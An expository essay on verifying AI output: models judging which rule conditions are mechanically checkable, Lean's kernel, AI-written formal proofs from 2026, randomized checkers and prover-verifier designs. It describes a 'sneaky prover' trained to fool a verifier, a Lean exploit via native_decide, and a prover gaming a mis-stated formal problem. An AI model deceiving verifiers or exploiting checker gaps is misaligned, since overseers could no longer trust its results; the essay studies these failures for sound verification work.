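Rhodes had four models classify single conditions taken from longer rules. Of these, 231 came from the European Union's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, and 73 came from the rules of a credit agent in use. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear-cut examples from other tests, but all four gave the same answer for only 35% of the AI Act conditions and 48% of the FINRA conditions. The table gives the share of conditions needing judgement that each model called decidable.

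| Model | Legal texts (78 conditions) | Credit agent (24 conditions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the legal texts and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a company couldn't just pick a model known to be careful. Rhodes suggests that the credit rules look mechanical because they name database fields. One forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent writes it, so reading it would show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

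The models also shared some mistakes. All four called the same 41 of the 73 credit conditions decidable, but seven of those needed judgement. These were the only such mistakes Claude Opus made, and the other three models made all of them too. If the errors had been independent, we would expect all four models to share only one or two. A vote among the models would therefore not have caught these seven.

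More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on the legal texts but did not make them much more accurate. On 71 conditions, the models disagreed at first but agreed under the new instructions. Their shared answer was right for 57.7% of these, while always answering "decidable" would have been right for 74.6%. On the credit rules, the instructions did not reduce disagreement.

### Settling the question by running the checker

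Rhodes proposes to stop relying on the models' opinions. The models may suggest which conditions are decidable, but a model then has to write a checker for each one, and the checker has to pass four tests:

1. It does more than hand the whole question back to a model.
2. It reads only information that the agent cannot write.
3. Its verdict changes when somebody changes the relevant facts.
4. Its verdict stays the same when somebody rewords the record without changing the facts.

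Rhodes had first tried simply accepting a checker if its verdicts matched those of a judging model. Checkers that matched the judge on some cases tended to match it on new ones, but this hardly depended on whether the condition was decidable. A program can reproduce a model's judgement, including its mistakes.

On the credit rules, the four tests admitted 20 conditions, of which 17 (85%) were decidable. Accepting every condition that all four models called decidable admitted 41, of which 34 (83%) were decidable. With only 20 conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the 85% runs from 64% to 95%, so these results do not establish that running the checkers selects conditions better than relying on the models' agreement. The tests rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called decidable, but they also rejected at least half of the 34 that the models had got right.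 Rhodes ran the checkers on 36 invented records, not on the credit agent's real ones.

The evidence for over-claiming is also thin. It rests on 24 conditions from one agent, which leaves each rate in the table's last column uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. For 20 of the 24, the credit agent's rule book requires both a program and a judge. Rhodes counts these as needing judgement, and counting them as decidable instead would leave only four conditions. On 53 whole FINRA rules sorted by a person, the models over-claimed on only 3% to 18% of those needing judgement and mostly erred on the side of caution. The four models are also old. A newer reasoning model over-claimed on 92% of the credit conditions, but it is small, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

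The second test is useful whatever the rates are, because a field that the agent fills in is never independent evidence of what the agent did. But a checker can pass all four tests and still cover only part of its rule. For example, one of the credit agent's obligations has three clauses, and its checker tests only one.

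## Proof assistants and other checkers outside the model

An agent that writes its own tests can build the same mistaken assumption into both the work and the tests. An agent that writes a mathematical proof can avoid this by submitting it to Lean, a program that checks each step against rules that people fixed in advance and that the agent cannot influence.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If h is such a function and p is a proof of P, then "h p", which applies h to p, is a proof of Q. The kernel, the small part of Lean that gives the verdict, checks "h p" as follows:

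1. It works out the type of h, which is "P implies Q".
2. It works out the type of p and compares it with P. If p proves something else, the kernel rejects the expression.
3. It concludes that "h p" proves Q, and compares Q with the statement that the author set out to prove.

A full proof is one large expression made of such pieces, and the kernel checks all of it. A few more rules cover induction, definitions and calculation. For instance, the kernel accepts 2 + 2 = 4 because both sides reduce to the same number under the definition of addition.

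People and models usually write short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and other parts of Lean expand these into full expressions. Those parts are much larger than the kernel and may have bugs. Because the kernel checks whatever they produce, a bug there should not make Lean accept a bad proof, though it can make Lean reject a good one.

Proofs also rest on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean comes with three that its developers know to be consistent. Authors can add others, and a false one could make any statement provable, so Lean records which axioms each proof uses and lists them on request.

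### Why the model can be unreliable

Suppose a share p of the proofs a model writes are valid, and a checker accepts all of these and a share f of the invalid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are valid is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose one in a million of a model's candidate proofs is valid, and a checker accepts all the valid ones and 1% of the invalid ones. Only about one accepted proof in 10,000 is then valid. If the checker accepts no invalid proofs, every accepted proof is valid, however rare valid candidates are. The model therefore doesn't need to represent validity at all. Even if it wrote symbols at random, any proof that a sound kernel accepted would be valid, though a better model would find one sooner.

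Like the checking programs in the puzzle experiments, the kernel adds no information by Shannon's measure, but it reliably carries out a computation that a language model might get wrong.

### Three formal proofs from 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof for Lean in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean version has about 13 million lines and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. People set some priorities, but they wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

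The agents made mistakes during the run. Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, describes a plan in which one agent wrongly assumed that certain series had coefficients with bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out the error, and the first dropped the plan. Agents also usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. These reviews saved work, but the theorem's validity does not depend on them, because the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof of a false statement.

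A proof assistant can help find errors in work that people have already reviewed. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious.

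The largest concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a claim in Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that closes the gap. So the classification was right, although one of its published proofs contained an error for 40 years.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was new mathematics. The conjecture concerns networks in which each point needs a colour, and each connection has a rule that determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other. In some networks, one colouring satisfies nearly all the rules, while in others no colouring satisfies more than a few. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds of network apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It implies that even slightly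 improving on the standard approximations is also NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

OpenAI released the Unique Games proof on October 6, 2026, as one of 372 results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of these results, and the Unique Games proof has one. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. A Lean version gives people a reason to rely on a theorem before anyone can explain why it is true.

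*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi), none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is only weak evidence that certificates help, because three results picked at random would all lack complete certificates about one time in five.

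### What a user still has to trust

Lean can display a false proof as correct if the proof relies on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a short example, which exploits a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. A command called native_decide lets a proof use results from compiled code. The proof could therefore establish both that the piece was empty and that it was not, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

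The kernel had worked as designed. Using native_decide adds an axiom that trusts the compiler, and this axiom is the fourth in the false proof's list. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A model that searches for anything Lean will accept might also find such bugs.

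Kernels can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions, without giving details, a bug that briefly let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture through in the summer of 2026. The usual protection is a second kernel written by other people. Anthropic ran its proof through two external checkers, so a false proof would have had to get past both as well as Lean.

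### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

A Lean proof has to contain every step, but some answers are easy to check without any proof. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a famous example in 1977. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers, the n × n matrices A and B, and gives the answer C. Recomputing the product by the school method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion if n is 1,000. Freivalds' test does this instead:

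1. Toss a coin for each of n positions to get a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result, to get A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if Cr differs from A(Br).

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² steps, so for n = 1,000 the whole round takes about three million.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns a matrix C that has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the test accepts C despite the error.

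A correct C always passes. To see why a wrong one passes at most half the time, let D = AB − C. Some entry d of D is not zero, say in column j. Now fix every coin toss except the one for position j. In the row that contains d, the entry of Dr is

s + d·rⱼ,

where s is the sum of the other terms. It is s if the last toss gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the test rejects C for the other. With 20 rounds of fresh tosses, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, this takes about 60 million steps, still far fewer than a billion.

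The bound holds for every wrong matrix, even one chosen to pass the check, provided the coins are tossed after the program gives its answer. If the program had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could put anything in the second column without being caught. Even a small error rate matters if the generator is rarely right. If only one answer in a million were right, as many as half the answers that passed 20 rounds could be wrong. Another 20 rounds would reduce that share to about one in a million.

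### Checking one answer at a time

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea into a general theory of program checking. A checker for a function f receives an input x and a program P that may have bugs, and it can run P on any inputs it likes. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer for x.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker rejects it.

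If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also take less time than computing f, not counting the time P takes, so it can't solve the problem again itself. It never certifies that P is correct on every input, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

Blum and Kannan showed how a checker can catch a program's mistakes by running the same program on further inputs. Suppose a program P reports that two networks, G and H, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points of one gives the other. The checker picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels, and runs P to test whether the result is the same as G. If G and H are different, a correct P always answers "same" when the checker picked G and "different" when it picked H. If they are really the same, the shuffled network carries no information about which one was picked, so P's answer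 has only an even chance of matching the pick. Over 20 such tests, at least one answer would almost certainly fail to match, exposing the mistake.

### Three ways to combine a model with a checker

Designs that pair a language model with an outside checker differ in how much of the checking the model does. An example task is finding the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, which is 53.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in 2024, mainly for planning. The model proposes a plan, and programs called critics test it for faults such as impossible moves, missed deadlines or overspending. If a critic finds a fault, a controller puts the criticism into a new prompt and the model tries again. This repeats until every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out. If these programs are sound, every plan that passes has all the properties they test. Other critics, which may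 be language models, judge matters such as style without any guarantee.

The critics receive only an answer, so they have to check it without further help from the model. A simple program can confirm that 53 divides both 212 and 159. To confirm that no larger number does, a critic would normally compute the greatest common divisor itself, which makes the model's answer unnecessary. A critic that has to confirm that a plan is the shortest possible has the same problem.

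In a prover–verifier game, the model learns to write answers that are easier to check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced the approach in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to school mathematics in 2024. A small model, the verifier, first learns from labelled solutions to predict whether a solution is right. A larger model then earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, provided they are right when it plays the "helpful prover" and wrong when it plays the "sneaky prover". The verifier trains on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

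A helpful prover might learn to write that 212 is 4 × 53, that 159 is 3 × 53, and that 4 and 3 have no common factor. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people given little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The verifier is a trained network, so its approval is only statistical evidence, and it may accept a kind of error that the sneaky prover never tried.

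Self-proving models, which Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2024, have to convince a fixed verifier of each answer. For 212 and 159, the model outputs 53 together with the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so it cannot be larger than 53. If the model answers 1, it needs integers x and y for which 212x + 159y = 1. There are none, because 212x + 159y is always a multiple of 53.

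Amit and colleagues' definition holds the verifier to a stricter standard than the model. The verifier must almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the input and whatever the model writes. The model only has to give a right answer and prove it for a large share of typical inputs. In their experiment, a small transformer trained only to give greatest common divisors was nearly always right but proved nothing. Training on accepted proofs let it prove about 60% of its answers, and further training with the verifier's verdicts as the reward raised this to about 78%. When the example proofs included intermediate steps, it proved more than 95%. A user can tell which answers lack a proof, which a high average accuracy would not show.

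A model that writes Lean proofs works in much the same way, with the kernel as the verifier. A verifier can also send the prover a series of random queries, as the checker for networks does. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such exchanges, with a powerful enough prover, can settle any problem that a computer can solve using polynomial memory. The theorem does not show that a language model could learn to be that prover.

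### When the formal statement is the wrong one

All these guarantees concern the property that the checker tests, which may differ from the property people care about. The specification gap is the difference between the two.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The intended formal statement is

for every N there is a p such that p > N **and** both p and p + 2 are prime.

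By mistake, the author writes

for every N there is a p such that **if** p > N **then** both p and p + 2 are prime.

An if–then statement is true whenever its condition is false. If p = 0, the condition is false for every whole number N from 0 upwards, because none of them is less than 0, so the second statement is true. Lean's kernel would correctly accept a few-line proof of this, but the proof would not establish anything about primes.

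One way to expose the mistake, if somebody thinks of it, is to replace "prime" with a property that no number has, such as being both even and odd. The intended statement then becomes false, but the proof of the mistaken one still works.

The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof for one of Paul Erdős's problems by exploiting an error in the formal statement. A system that searches for any proof the kernel will accept is likely to find such errors. The risk is greater when the model also writes the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's prover does this when researchers give it a problem in ordinary language.

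The gap is very small for Fermat's Last Theorem. Its statement takes one line, and a program confirmed that it matches the one already in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state because its list includes 16 infinite families of one type and 26 exceptional groups. Even so, a reader who trusts the kernel only has to read the final statement and its definitions, not all 43.1 million lines.

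New results often have no trusted formal statement to compare against, so somebody has to read the formal statement and check that it matches the original problem. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the release's formal statements. One formalisation team described in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) how its members checked the critical statements by hand.

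A formal proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, allow a smooth flow to break down in finite time. It announced a written proof and a Lean version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean lemmas often put stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. A lemma with stronger conditions covers fewer cases, so checking it does not establish the paper's version.

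The theorem does not depend on the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a reader cannot rely on the Lean certificate for every step in the paper.

Experts can also disagree about which statement was intended. In October, OpenAI's models proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Five outside physicists compared the Lean version with the official prize problem and said they were satisfied that the two corresponded, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description excludes "weak existence" unless the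 proof also establishes further properties, and that OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense. Rerunning the kernel can't resolve this disagreement, which is about what the prize problem requires.

### Misreadings that leave no trace

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, apply some of Lean's rigor to arguments in ordinary language. A model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Language models then judge each change separately. An unstated premise should show up as a change without a justification.

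The researchers tested this on 95 proofs with planted errors. Judges that worked step by step caught 94.7% of them, compared with 83.2% for judges that assessed each proof as a whole. The advantage was largest for hidden premises (90.6% against 62.5%), and there was none for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, as the researchers had predicted. But the judges are not sound checkers. The system certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level problems, and about nine of those answers were wrong. Ordinary judges were about as precise when they accepted the same number of answers.

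Under their proposition on unobservable errors, a checker that works from the states alone cannot detect an error that changes none of the states and leaves every justification valid. Better judges would not remove this limit. Suppose a problem asks for arrangements with at most three red balls, and the first state has "at least three". Every later step may be valid, and the result may correctly answer the "at least" problem. A correct solution to that problem could have the same states, so the checker can't tell from them which problem the user set.

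The same holds for a Lean proof of a mistranslated statement. Saldivar and Slivinski's system therefore has a separate judge compare the first state with the original problem. This gives the checker the missing information, but the judge is a language model and may misread the problem in the same way.

### Why code suits this division of labour

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, identifies three features that make code unusually easy to learn, and they also make it easy to check. Its syntax is strict, so a program can check whether code is well formed. Many errors are local, so an error message can show the line and the mismatch. Its parts combine predictably, so people can check one without examining the rest.

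Lean proofs are code and have all three features. Dozens of agents could work on Fermat's Last Theorem at once because each theorem's proof needed only the statements of the theorems it used. When a proof failed, the agent got an error message about a particular step, which is more useful than being told only that the proof failed.

Zhao also ranks tasks by the feedback they give a learner. Compiling code and checking formal proofs are on the top level, where a procedure can settle every case. Testing a program is one level lower, since a failed test reveals a fault but passed tests never confirm that there are none. Zhao places the halting problem on the bottom level, among tasks where no observation helps. That seems wrong, because running a program can show that it halts. The problem fits better beside testing, since no run can show that a program will never halt.

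Code that passes every mechanical check can still do the wrong thing. The invoice program that skips unreadable lines could be well formed and free of type errors. A proof could even establish that the program correctly adds up every line it can read, although the user wanted the total of all the invoices.

### Properties without such a checker

Many properties that people care about have no sound checker, for different reasons.

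| Property | Why no program can settle it from the output | What people use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The library is open | It depends on the world outside | A phone call, a document or a sensor |
| A new drug works | Nobody knows the relevant facts yet | Laboratory tests and clinical trials |
| A conflict of interest is material | The rule requires judgement | Expert reviewers, or models trained on their verdicts |
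| An essay is well written | Readers apply different standards | Panels of readers or model judges |
| A large program never fails | A proof may be possible but too expensive | Tests, code review and proofs for the critical parts |

These substitutes can give wrong verdicts, but some can include a sound checker for part of the task. For instance, a program can confirm that a cited document exists and contains a quoted sentence, and a person can then decide whether the sentence supports the claim.

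Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that the trade-off between guarantees and breadth is a general law. In the formula C × S ≤ k, C is one minus the system's worst error rate, S is the length of the shortest description of its possible inputs and outputs, and k is a constant below 1. The formula does not work as it stands. A perfect calculator has C = 1, so S would have to be less than one bit, which is too short to describe anything. Floridi exempts very simple systems, but S is still a poor measure of breadth, because "all possible texts" is a short description of an enormous range of inputs.

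Floridi recommends surrounding a small, formally verified core with learned parts that handle messy inputs, a design that does not depend on the formula. In a self-driving car, for example, engineers might prove that the braking controller always stops the car in time when it receives the correct distance to an obstacle. But a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, and the proof does not cover the network's mistakes.
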